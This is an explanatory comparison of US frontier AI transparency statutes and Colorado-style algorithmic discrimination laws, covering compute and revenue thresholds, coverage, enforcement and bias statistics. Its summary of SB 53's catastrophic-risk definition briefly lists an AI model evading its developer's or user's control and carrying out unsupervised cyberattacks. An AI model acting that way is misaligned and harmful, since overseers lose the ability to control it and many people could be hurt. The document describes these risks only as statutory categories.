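# Frontier AI transparency laws and algorithmic discrimination laws compared

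## Two kinds of AI law and where they stand

American legislatures have written two kinds of AI law. The first requires the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier models, to disclose how they manage the risk of a catastrophe, such as a biological attack planned with a model's help. California, New York and Illinois have laws of this kind. The second applies to organisations that use automated tools to decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. It was originally meant to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which is unlawful unequal treatment or impact, on grounds such as race or sex, that results from using such a tool.

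Colorado passed the best-known algorithmic discrimination law in 2024. In May 2026, before that law took effect, the state replaced it with one that relies on notices to the people affected and human review of decisions that go against them. The new act has no separate duty to prevent discrimination, though older anti-discrimination law still applies. States have also passed many narrower laws on single products, such as companion chatbots and deepfakes. National Law Review (2026) treats these laws as a separate group.

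### From the model to the applicant

An AI product can pass through three organisations before it affects anybody. Suppose a company trains a general language model that can draft letters and write programs. A software vendor pays for access to the model and builds a tool on it that reads job applications and ranks the applicants. A retailer in Denver buys the tool and uses it to hire a manager, inviting the top ten applicants to interview and not contacting the rest.

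Frontier laws apply to the first company. Its duties come from training and releasing a very large model, and don't depend on whether a vendor builds a hiring tool on it. The retailer has no direct duties under these laws, but National Law Review points out that they may affect the questions it asks its suppliers and the promises it gets in its contracts.

Colorado's new act attaches to the other two. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to "automated decision-making technology" (ADMT), which processes personal data and produces output, such as a score or a ranking, that someone uses in a decision about an individual. The output must "materially influence" a consequential decision, roughly one about a person's access to work, housing, credit, insurance, education, health care or public services. A ranking that settles who gets an interview would almost certainly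 qualify. The act would not apply to a tool that only summarised the applications for a manager to read, with no score, ranking or recommendation.

The vendor must tell the retailer what the tool is for and where it falls short. The retailer must give notice that it uses such a tool, and must explain the tool's part in the decision within thirty days of turning the applicant down. The retailer owes the applicant some of the details only to the extent that the vendor has supplied them, so if the vendor leaves those out, the applicant may not get them either.

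In a frontier law, the "developer" is the company that trained the model, but in the Colorado act it is usually the vendor, and the retailer is the "deployer". The company that trained the model can also be a developer under the Colorado act if it designs or markets the model as a component of a tool for such decisions. It does not become one merely because a vendor builds the model into a hiring tool without the company's actual knowledge. Supply chains often include more than three companies, and Byte Back (2026) reported that the draft rules Colorado's attorney general published in August 2026 would have extended obligations to "midstream developers".

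### What computing power measures

A frontier law has to identify the most capable models before anyone knows exactly what they can do. American frontier laws do this using training compute, the total number of additions and multiplications performed in training a model. These calculations repeatedly adjust the model's weights, the numerical settings that determine how it turns an input into an output, based on a huge stock of text and other data.

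California's SB 53 draws its line at 10^26 operations, a one followed by twenty-six zeros. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), better known as SB 5, uses the same figure and counts later rounds of training along with the first. For language models there is a common rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. Training a model with one trillion weights on 17 trillion tokens takes about 1.02 × 10^26 operations, just over the threshold. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would take about 3,200 years to do this. Ten thousand such chips would take about four months if they never idled.

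Training compute is a useful measure because a company can calculate it in advance from its own plans and hardware. But it is only a rough guide to a model's ability, and a rougher one to its danger, since better training methods can produce the same ability with less compute. Compute hardly matters for algorithmic discrimination laws. The Colorado act would apply to the Denver retailer's tool even if the tool ran on a small model, or on a statistical formula with no language model in it.

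### The attorney general

A state's attorney general is its chief legal officer and can sue companies on the state's behalf. Attorneys general have long enforced consumer-protection law, and legislatures have largely made them responsible for enforcing AI laws as well. Only the attorney general can enforce Illinois' frontier law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The Colorado act likewise gives Colorado's attorney general sole authority to enforce its disclosure duties and consumer rights, and it treats a violation as a deceptive trade practice.

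The applicant in Denver therefore has no private right of action, meaning she cannot sue under the AI law herself. She can complain to the attorney general, and she can sue under the older anti-discrimination statutes if she has evidence of discrimination. If the attorney general takes up her complaint and thinks the fault can be fixed, the retailer first gets sixty days to fix it, which lawyers call a cure period.

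Colorado's attorney general will enforce the act and also write the rules that settle much of what it means. Statutes tend to leave phrases like "materially influence" open, and an agency then defines them in rules that have legal force. *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, the attorney general's page on the process, explains that the act requires the office to adopt rules before January 2027.

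### Why the states moved first

U.S. states can legislate on employment, insurance and consumer protection without federal permission. Congress can override them, because valid federal law displaces conflicting state law (preemption). A single federal statute could settle most of the questions that states are now answering separately, but Congress has not passed one as of early December 2026.

*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) covers a Washington panel on 1 December with Republican Utah legislator Doug Fiefia, the head of a technology trade group and the head of a privacy organisation. None of the three predicted a comprehensive federal AI law within a year. Fiefia argued that states had stepped in because Congress had not acted. Illinois governor JB Pritzker gave the same reason more bluntly when he signed his state's frontier law, saying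 that many in Washington "are captive to special interests" that profit from an unregulated industry, according to the Daily Herald.

State politicians have an interest in telling the story that way, but the record supports the main point. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Congress thus neither blocked state AI laws nor replaced them with a federal one. The same article cites a count of 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. The count comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that wants one national standard and so has an incentive to make the number look large, but even half as many bills would be a lot.

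The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act of July 2026, would apply only to developers that train models above 10^26 operations. It would not change rules for deployers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Its Democratic sponsor is now rewriting it, and Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) cites a report that her Republican co-author has not agreed to the changes. Democrats won both houses in November but face a Republican president, which makes the scope and timing of any new law uncertain, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Lau and colleagues think the states may well move faster.

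### The statutes in December 2026

The table covers the main American statutes of both kinds, with the European Union's AI Act for comparison.

| Statute | Whom it binds | Signed or passed | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with more duties for the large ones | September 2025 | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | December 2025 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
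| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers, chiefly the large ones | 6 July 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties start 1 January 2028 |
| Colorado SB 24-205 | Developers and deployers of "high-risk" AI systems | 17 May 2024 | Never took effect; the start date was to be 30 June 2026 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Developers (mostly vendors) and deployers of ADMT | 14 May 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027; a court order delays enforcement |
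| Illinois HB 3773 | Employers that use AI in hiring, promotion and other job decisions | August 2024 | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers and employment agencies that use automated hiring or promotion tools | 2021 | The city has enforced it since July 2023 |
| Connecticut SB 5 | Frontier developers; employers that use automated employment tools; some other AI businesses | 27 May 2026 | Frontier section in force since 1 October 2026; employer notices cover tools deployed from 1 October 2027 |
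| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers of AI systems, and providers of general-purpose models | 2024 | In force in stages since August 2024; main high-risk duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |

Published accounts differ by a day or two on when several of the laws were signed. For instance, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Colorado Revises Its AI Act* gives 15 May for Colorado's law, while CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* says it was signed on Thursday, which was the 14th.

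The three state frontier laws closely resemble each other. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them "substantially harmonized" and a de facto national standard, reasoning that companies will offer the same models in every state. That seems right for the laws' main requirements but too strong for some of the others. Illinois requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, and Latham & Watkins finds no similar requirement in California or New York.

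Colorado's law is the least stable of those compared here, because the state has replaced its 2024 act. The main duty in that act was reasonable care, which means taking the precautions a reasonable person would take, as judged by a court after the fact. The act also required internal controls, including an annual impact assessment, which is a written study of a system's purpose, the data it uses and the risks it poses to the people subject to it. According to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026), the replacement omits the duty of care, the deployer's risk management programme, the impact assessment, and the duty to report discovered discrimination to the attorney general.

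The replacement is not quite settled either. Colorado adopted its rules around 20 November, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), but they still had to go through a formal legal opinion and publication. An order in a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also holds back enforcement for now, so businesses in Colorado have a firm compliance date but don't know when enforcement will begin.

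### "Transparency" and "frontier"

People often call the first kind of statute a "transparency law," and California encouraged this by naming SB 53 the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. In that title, "frontier" refers to the regulated party, a company that trains a very large model. "Transparency" refers to a method of regulation in which a legislature requires someone to disclose information, expecting that the disclosure will change behaviour or let others act on it. Legislatures can also require disclosure from other parties and regulate frontier developers in other ways.

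Colorado's 2026 act is the clearest example of a deployer law that is mainly a transparency law. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank on data protection, describes the revision as a move from an algorithmic discrimination framework to a transparency-focused one. The act still goes beyond disclosure by giving people the right to correct their data and to have a person reconsider the decision. Connecticut's rules for employers are closer to pure transparency rules. They require no risk assessments or internal governance, and Holland & Knight (2026) observes that the law does not address "algorithmic discrimination". A deployer law can also prohibit discrimination directly. Illinois HB 3773 requires employers to give notice and forbids them to use AI in a way that has a discriminatory effect.

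Illinois's frontier law goes beyond disclosure by requiring an outside audit of the developer's compliance. Connecticut's SB 5 departs further from the usual pattern. Its formal name is the Connecticut Artificial Intelligence Responsibility and Transparency Act (Proskauer, *Connecticut Enacts New AI Law*, 2026), but its section on frontier developers does not make them publish a safety framework. That section protects employees who report a catastrophic risk and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. The duties to notify people outside the company are in other parts of the act, which apply to employers, sellers of AI subscriptions and operators of companion chatbots.

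## Who is covered

Frontier laws cover companies based on thresholds for the computing power used to train a model and for company revenue. Colorado's act has no such thresholds. It applies to anyone doing business in the state who uses certain tools in certain decisions, and most of the dispute over its scope is about how much the tool must influence the decision.

### The frontier thresholds

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in an online archive of AI laws, gives the definitions in full. The threshold of 10^26 operations applies only to foundation models, which must be trained on a broad data set, designed for general use and adaptable to many different tasks. A system that only forecasts the weather would not qualify, however much computing went into it.

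The total includes the computing used for the first training run and for any later fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), reinforcement learning (training that rewards good answers) or other material changes. If a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations on the first run and 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, neither stage exceeds the threshold alone, but the total of 1.1 × 10^26 makes the result a frontier model. Without this rule, a developer could stop the first run just short of the threshold and call the remaining training something else.

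A frontier developer is a person who has trained, or started to train, such a model and has used or intends to use that much computing. A developer therefore gains this status when training starts, even if it has nothing to sell yet. A large frontier developer is one whose gross revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. A parent company above that threshold therefore can't avoid the heavier duties by putting its laboratory in a subsidiary with no sales.

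New York passed the RAISE Act with a test based on computing spending, then amended it to use California's two thresholds. Illinois' SB 315 also uses them.

SB 53 does not name the companies it covers. Those usually thought to be covered are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which all train very large general models and have revenue, their own or an affiliate's, well above $500 million. Other big technology companies easily exceed the revenue threshold and may exceed the computing threshold too, but developers seldom publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it.

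### From "substantial factor" to "materially influence"

Colorado's 2024 act covered an AI system that made a consequential decision or was a "substantial factor" in making one. According to *SB 189*, Rice's chart comparing the two Colorado laws for the Future of Privacy Forum, for a system to be a substantial factor, its output had to assist in the decision and be "capable of altering the outcome", but did not have to actually alter it.

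The 2026 act replaces this with "materially influence". The output must be more than a de minimis (trivial) factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people, recommending one of them, or limiting the decision-maker's choices. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses don't count. Both Rice and the employment law firm Ogletree (2026) read this as a higher threshold than the old one.

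A manager at the Denver retailer might glance at the tool's ranking, put it aside, interview all twenty applicants and pick one. The 2024 test would probably have covered this use of the tool, because the ranking could have changed the result. Under the 2026 wording, the retailer can argue that the ranking had no effect.

But only the manager knows whether that is true. The legislature left this problem to the attorney general, expressly allowing the office to create presumptions, and the office has changed its answer over time. In August it asked the public to choose between two standards. According to National Law Review's *Colorado Seeks Input on Proposed AI Regs Ahead of Rulemaking Hearing* (2026), the lower standard would presume material influence if the output was about the person, the decision-maker reviewed it or used it to screen information, and the outcome agreed with it. The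 October draft kept a similar presumption.

The version that Colorado adopted in November, quoted in the recruiters' newsletter *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), seems to go further. The presumption now applies when a tool produces a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person and the deployer reviews it before or during the decision. The conditions Staney quotes don't require the outcome to match the tool's output. A decision that went against the tool is now evidence the employer can use to rebut the presumption. The employer can also show that the decision-maker independently analysed substantial other information and had the time, authority and expertise to do so.

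The rules include an example similar to the Denver one, in which a hiring manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at each candidate's AI score. The presumption applies because she saw the score, though she can probably rebut it with evidence of her own review. She can't rebut it if she hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else.

A tool can be covered even if no one reads a score. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) notes that the rules also cover output that filters or narrows what the decision-maker sees, and tools that decide without meaningful human involvement. So the act also covers an applicant whom the software removed before the manager opened the file.

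In practice, the presumption moves the law a good way back towards the 2024 test. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked the state, on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, to narrow the October draft's presumption to the statutory standard. He has a point, since the statute requires an effect on the outcome and the rule presumes one. But the statute expressly allows the attorney general to adopt presumptions, and an employer that keeps records can rebut this one.

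The more practical difficulty is that a deployer must give notice before it uses a covered tool, but the evidence that would rebut the presumption exists only after the decision. An employer that skips the notice is relying on every manager to do a proper independent review and write it down. Most will find it simpler to treat any tool that scores people as covered. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) takes a similar view, noting that there would be no reason to use the tool if its output were a trivial factor.

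### Domains, exclusions and small businesses

The decision must also fall in one of the act's seven domains, which include work, housing and public services. The 2024 act had an eighth, legal services, which the replacement as enacted omits. A decision about price or terms counts if it is likely to materially limit someone's access to something in the seven domains. The act does not cover advertising, fraud prevention, cybersecurity or routine scheduling.

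National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the adopted rules now expressly include loan servicing and debt collection in "financial or lending services." A borrower may therefore have rights over a decision on her repayment plan years after she got the loan.

The act covers less of insurance, health care and government services than its list of domains suggests. Insurers that are subject to Colorado's existing law on insurance algorithms count as compliant in their insurance business, and most of the act does not apply to health-care organisations under the federal health privacy law, HIPAA. Both still have to follow the act when they hire. Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) reports that the attorney general's office considers state and local governments to be outside the act and only encourages them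 to comply. On that reading, the government services domain mainly covers private organisations that help to decide who gets a public benefit, even though the list names eligibility and renewal decisions.

The act also excludes some technologies altogether, among them calculators, spell-checkers and firewalls. Three of the exclusions will matter to ordinary offices:

- Spreadsheets, if they require human analysis and do not use machine learning or a large language model.
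- Tools that a person uses solely to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information for human review.
- Chatbots that give consumers information or recommendations, if nobody has marketed, configured or intended them for consequential decisions and an acceptable use policy forbids that use.

Under the 2024 act, a deployer with 50 or fewer full-time employees could avoid some duties if it met certain conditions. The 2026 act removed this exemption, along with most of the duties it covered, so a landlord with two flats and a subscription to a tenant-scoring service is now a deployer on the same terms as a national bank. California's rules on automated decisions, which also start to apply on 1 January 2027, cover only businesses subject to the state's privacy act. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) discusses this contrast under the heading "Vastly different thresholds".

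### Hiring only, or current employees too?

Lawyers disagree about whether the Colorado act protects current employees or only job applicants. Rice concluded that it appears to cover "solely hiring decisions". Ogletree tells employers that the act also covers pay, promotion and similar decisions about their current staff.

Rice analysed the bill before it passed, but the enacted law kept the wording that supports her reading. It defines the employment domain as "employment or an employment opportunity that creates or may create an employer-employee relationship". A pay rise doesn't create that relationship, because it already exists.

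The rest of the statute makes that reading hard to defend. The definition of "consumer" includes "an employee" and, separately, a job applicant, and the first would be nearly redundant in a law that covered only hiring. An "adverse outcome" includes a decision that terminates an opportunity or reduces compensation for it. Those words are not conclusive by themselves, since an insurer can terminate a policy, but "compensation" is an unlikely term for insurance or housing. The phrase about creating a relationship could also be meant to distinguish employees from independent contractors.

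The attorney general's office evidently shares the wider view. *Colorado's AI Rules Come Into Focus* (National Law Review, 2026) describes an example from the October draft in which an internal tool scores candidates for promotion. The draft presumes that the score influenced the decision even though the manager interviewed every candidate. A court could still side with Rice, but the text is better read as covering promotion, pay and dismissal as well as hiring. It probably does not cover independent contractors.

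### Five hard cases

Frontier laws don't cover a bank for scoring loans with a simple regression, a formula that multiplies each fact about the borrower, such as income or past defaults, by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Fitting a regression with 30 variables to a million past loans takes roughly 30² × 1,000,000 operations, or about 10^9. A frontier law's threshold is about 10^17 times higher, and it applies only to general-purpose models, which this formula is not.

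Colorado's act covers the formula, since a loan officer uses the score in a lending decision. The act's definition of "developer" excludes tools built for internal use, so the bank is only a deployer, provided it doesn't supply the formula to others. If a loan officer keeps the formula in a workbook, the bank might claim the spreadsheet exclusion. That defence would be risky because the act does not define "machine learning", and textbooks often treat regression as a basic form of it. The defence fails if the workbook approves or rejects people without human analysis.

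Both kinds of law can apply to a frontier laboratory that screens its own job applicants. SB 53 applies because the laboratory trains a very large model, regardless of how it hires. The Colorado act applies if the laboratory does business in Colorado and uses a tool to rank applicants who live there or want a job there. The laboratory is then a deployer like the Denver retailer, even if the tool runs on its own frontier model.

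Suppose **a start-up fine-tunes an open-weight model**, one whose developer lets anyone download the weights. The model has one trillion weights, and the start-up trains it further on 100 million tokens of old job applications. By the rule of thumb for training compute, this fine-tuning takes 6 × 10^20 operations, less than a hundred-thousandth of the threshold.

SB 53's definition of a frontier model counts the original training run along with later fine-tuning, so the start-up's version may be a frontier model if the original run was big enough. But a frontier developer must have used, or intend to use, that much computing power. The start-up used almost none of it, so the better reading is that it has no duties under SB 53.

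The start-up has more duties under the Colorado act. If it sells its version of the model as a hiring tool, it is a developer and must document the tool for its customers. The company that released the weights generally isn't a developer, because the act excludes an earlier developer when an unaffiliated person changes the system's intended use. Coverage is harder to work out when the start-up sells to a software vendor that builds the model into a larger product for employers. The "midstream" duties that Byte Back found in the August draft were meant for chains like this.

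A laboratory above SB 53's computing threshold and below its revenue threshold is a frontier developer but not a large one. It must publish a short report with each new frontier model, giving basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. It must also report critical safety incidents, and it must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It doesn't have to publish a frontier AI framework or summarise its risk assessments.

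Because investment isn't revenue, a laboratory could raise several billion dollars, train a model well past 10^26 operations, sell nothing and remain in the lighter tier. That is hard to reconcile with the statute's instructions for updating the definition, which describe large frontier developers as "well-resourced".

If a manager asks a general chatbot to rank CVs, her request changes nothing under a frontier law, but it raises a difficult question in Colorado because the chatbot's use policy may forbid this use.

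The wording suggests that the exclusion doesn't cover the manager's use of the chatbot. The exclusion fails if "a person" intended the technology for use in a consequential decision, as the manager did. It is also written for technology that communicates with consumers, and here the user is the employer. Another reading is that the exclusion applies to the product however an employer uses it. The maker didn't market the chatbot for hiring and its policy prohibits that use, so the chatbot wouldn't be a covered technology and the employer would owe the applicants nothing under the law. But it would be strange for the employer to escape the law by breaking its supplier's rules.

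The employer is therefore probably a deployer, and the ranking probably materially influences the hiring decision. Barnes & Thornburg warn that recruiters and managers may be using public AI tools on their own initiative, so some companies will become deployers without knowing it. The chatbot's maker would have no duty to supply documentation, because it neither sold nor configured the chatbot for hiring.

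The employer would not be covered if the manager had asked only for summaries, but would be if the summaries ended with a recommendation. Leaving out the numbers would not avoid coverage either, since the October draft treated a list from "strongest" to "weakest" as enough.

### How many organisations

There is no official count of the organisations each kind of law binds, but the frontier laws clearly bind far fewer. The five developers usually named are a reasonable minimum. Other large technology companies, some foreign developers and a few laboratories in the lower tier might bring the total to ten or fifteen.

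Colorado's figure is much harder to estimate. The act's budget provision gives the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming it will need two-fifths of one full-time employee. That is a forecast of the state's extra work, and it is almost no help in estimating how many businesses have to comply. Crenshaw complained in October that the department had published no quantitative analysis of compliance costs. Such an analysis would normally have to start with a count of the businesses covered.

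By a rough estimate, Colorado has at least thousands of deployers, and quite possibly tens of thousands. The state has well over 100,000 businesses with employees. If one in fifty uses software that ranks or scores job applicants, that makes more than 2,000 deployers from hiring alone, before adding lenders, landlords and colleges. One in fifty is a guess, and probably a low one, because ordinary recruitment software now includes such features. Even 2,000 is more than a hundred times the number of frontier developers, and the attorney general has less than half of one additional employee to deal with these deployers.

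### Is computing power a good test?

Critics of the frontier thresholds say that computing power is a poor measure of danger and becomes a worse one over time, because better training methods keep reducing the computing needed to reach a given level of ability. If that amount halved every year, a developer in 2028 could match a 2026 model trained with 10^26 operations by using 2.5 × 10^25, a quarter of the threshold, and would have no obligations under these laws. Developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, which transfers some of the ability with a fraction of the computing.

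As chips get cheaper, more companies will be able to afford 10^26 operations, including some well behind the leaders. A law intended for the frontier would then cover these companies too, though those below the revenue threshold would avoid the heavier duties.

California's legislature conceded part of this in the act's findings. It wrote that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that further legislation may be needed then. It also wrote that it aimed to track the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies. The legislature therefore knowingly accepted that the act could miss a dangerous model that was cheap to build.

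The compute threshold only has to identify the companies that must assess danger, not measure the danger itself. SB 53 requires a large developer above the threshold to describe the capability thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. Testing models' abilities would identify those companies more accurately, but it would give a developer that preferred not to be covered a reason to test badly. A company also knows its training compute in advance, whereas the Denver retailer can't be as sure whether its system will "materially influence" a decision, because that depends on how a manager uses a ranking each time.

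This is a better argument for using computing power as the measure than for setting the threshold at 10^26. The number needs regular revision, but SB 53 requires only a regular review. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must assess whether the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer still fit the companies they were meant for. It must consider thresholds in federal law and international standards, and comments from academics, industry and others. It must also consider whether companies can tell in advance that they are covered, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result.

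However, the department can only recommend changes. Unless the legislature passes them, the threshold stays at 10^26 even as the technology advances. New York and Illinois would each have to amend their own statutes to match any change, so the threshold, which is now the same in all three states, could easily come to differ between them.

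## Which harm each law addresses

Algorithmic discrimination happens often, and each person affected usually loses something limited, such as a job interview. People can detect it only by comparing the results of many decisions. A catastrophe involving a frontier model would be rare and enormous, and there is no series of past cases for calculating its likelihood.

### Algorithmic discrimination

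The Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024) defines algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" based on protected traits, which include race, sex, age, disability, religion, limited English proficiency, reproductive health and veteran status.

The act relied on existing anti-discrimination law to determine when a difference between groups was "unlawful", rather than creating a new test. That law recognises two theories of discrimination. National Law Review's *Federal Enforcement of Disparate Impact Is Receding* (2026) explains them as they apply under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on job discrimination. Disparate treatment occurs when an employer intentionally treats someone less favourably because of a protected trait. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral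 practice falls more harshly on a protected group, which can be unlawful even if nobody intended it.

If the Denver retailer set its tool to score women lower, that would be disparate treatment. If the tool gave lower scores to anyone who had spent a year out of work, it would probably exclude more mothers than fathers. That could be disparate impact, unless the retailer could show that a year out of work helps predict who will do the job well.

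The Supreme Court first recognised disparate-impact liability in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971, and Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991, according to Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability*. Duke Power required diplomas and general test scores for its better jobs. These requirements excluded far more Black workers than white workers, and the company could not show that they measured the ability to do the work.

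Colorado's definition excluded a company's testing of its own system for bias, and its use of AI to widen a pool of applicants or customers in order to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination. Private clubs were also exempt. An employer that runs its tool on last year's applications to see whether it disfavours women may well get a discriminatory result, and without the exclusion for testing, that check could count against it.

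The definition sets no minimum amount of harm, so unlawful treatment of a single applicant is enough.

### Catastrophic risk

SB 53 does set a minimum, and a high one. In AGORA's copy of the statute, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or release of one, will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

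- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition leaves out much serious harm. If a model gave bad medical advice that injured 500 people in 500 separate conversations, no single incident would be large enough to qualify. If engineers relied on a model's faulty calculation and a bridge fell on 60 people, the number would be high enough, but the conduct would not be on the list. An attack on a power grid might also fall outside the definition if a criminal gang directed the model step by step, because the cyberattack clause requires a lack of human oversight. The legislature's findings describe the danger more broadly,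 as "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking".

There are also three express exclusions. The first covers information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, so a developer could point to a chemistry textbook but not to a rival's chatbot. The second covers lawful activity of the federal government, which would include lawful military use. The third covers harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

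The two definitions hardly overlap. A hiring tool built on a frontier model could wrongly reject a million women without killing anyone or destroying property, so SB 53's definition would not apply. The definitions also differ in timing. Colorado's describes a result, although the duty of care attached to it covered foreseeable risks. SB 53's describes a risk, and developers must report actual harm from that risk as a critical safety incident.

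### A hiring round in numbers

Suppose a retail chain uses a tool to rank 400 applicants, 200 men and 200 women, and selects 100 of the men and 70 of the women for interviews. The selection rates are 50% for men and 35% for women, a ratio of 0.35 ÷ 0.50 = 0.70.

The chain fails the four-fifths rule, a common rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal bodies adopted in 1978.

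The next step is to check whether the gap could be luck. The overall selection rate is 170 out of 400, or 0.425. If men and women really had the same chance of selection, the difference between their rates would typically vary by about 0.049 from one round to the next, and the observed difference is about three times that:

z = (0.50 − 0.35) ÷ √(0.425 × 0.575 × (1/200 + 1/200)) ≈ 0.15 ÷ 0.049 ≈ 3.0

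Chance alone would produce a gap this large, in one direction or the other, about once in 400 rounds.

The ratio and the significance test can give different results. A small shop that selects 10 of 20 men and 7 of 20 women has a ratio of 0.70, which fails the four-fifths rule, but z is only about 1.0, and chance would produce a gap this large roughly one time in three. A national employer that selects 50% of 10,000 men and 47% of 10,000 women passes the rule with a ratio of 0.94, yet its z is above 4. Significance tests can therefore miss a real bias at a small employer, while at a very large one they can detect a tiny bias that is almost certainly real.

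At the chain, 130 women got no interview. About 30 of them would have got one if the tool had selected women at the men's rate, but none of the 130 can tell whether she is among the 30. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2020) gives a similar example of a bank that refuses loans through its website. The customer can't see why the bank refused her, or whether it refuses a disproportionate share of women. The organisation may not know either, unless someone has compared the rates for women and men.

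The sum still does not prove unlawful discrimination. For one thing, the chain may have added together applicants for different jobs:

| Job | Men selected | Women selected | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 90 of 150 | 45 of 75 | 60% for both |
| Office | 10 of 50 | 25 of 125 | 20% for both |
| Total | 100 of 200 | 70 of 200 | 50% for men, 35% for women |

Here the tool selects men and women at identical rates for each job. The overall gap appears only because more women applied for the office job, which was harder to get.

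If all 400 people applied for one job, this explanation does not apply, but the employer still has a defence. Under Title VII, the person suing must identify a particular practice that causes the disparity. The employer can then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. For example, a delivery company may require a driving licence even if fewer women than men in the area hold one. If the employer succeeds, the person suing can still win by identifying an alternative that discriminates less.

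### Four years without a catastrophe

For catastrophic risk there is no equivalent of the 400 applications. Take the four years since ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and assume that no incident in that time met SB 53's definition. If catastrophes happen independently at a constant average rate of r a year, the chance of seeing none in four years is e^(−4r). A 95% upper bound is the rate at which four empty years would happen only 5% of the time:

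e^(−4r) = 0.05, so r = 3.0 ÷ 4 ≈ 0.75 a year

The record alone therefore can't rule out a rate of three catastrophes every four years. Few people would believe in a rate that high, but their reasons must come from outside the record. It would take about 300 years without a catastrophe to lower the upper bound to one a century. Even that assumes a constant rate, and a year without a catastrophe using the models of 2023 is weak evidence about the models of 2026.

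None of this shows that the risk is high, because four years without an incident would also be likely if the true rate were one in a million.

The alternative is to estimate each part of the risk separately. Suppose that five groups a year seriously try to make a biological weapon, that a model gives one in ten of them help they could not get elsewhere, and that one in fifty of those then succeeds. That gives 5 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.01 catastrophes a year, or one a century. These numbers are invented, and the real ones are very uncertain. If each of the three could be three times higher or lower, the result ranges from about one catastrophe in 2,700 years to more than one every four years. Tests of a model mainly help estimate the one-in-ten figure, because they can show whether the model gives expert-level help, but not how many people will ask for it or what they will manage to do with it.

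California's legislature relied on this kind of indirect evidence. The findings in SB 53 cite advances in what models can do, an expert report for the governor and testimony at hearings, but no past catastrophe. A sceptic can fairly call this evidence thin, but waiting for more would mean waiting for the disasters the law is meant to prevent. Thin evidence also supports making developers disclose what they know better than it supports telling them how to build their models.

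### Bias in tools already in use

Discrimination by automated tools has a much longer record. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a British medical school that used a program to choose among applicants in the 1980s. The program reproduced the staff's bias against women and people from immigrant backgrounds because the school had based it on past admissions.

Removing the protected trait from the data doesn't necessarily prevent discrimination, because other facts about a person can stand in for it. COMPAS, a tool that some American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend, does not take race as an input. A 2016 investigation led by the journalist Julia Angwin found that its predictions were correct about 61% of the time, but that among defendants who did not reoffend, it was almost twice as likely to label Black defendants as higher risk as white defendants. In a separate experiment,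 Datta and colleagues created simulated internet users, declared some male and some female, and recorded the advertisements Google showed them. The simulated men more often saw advertisements from a career coaching agency that promised large salaries.

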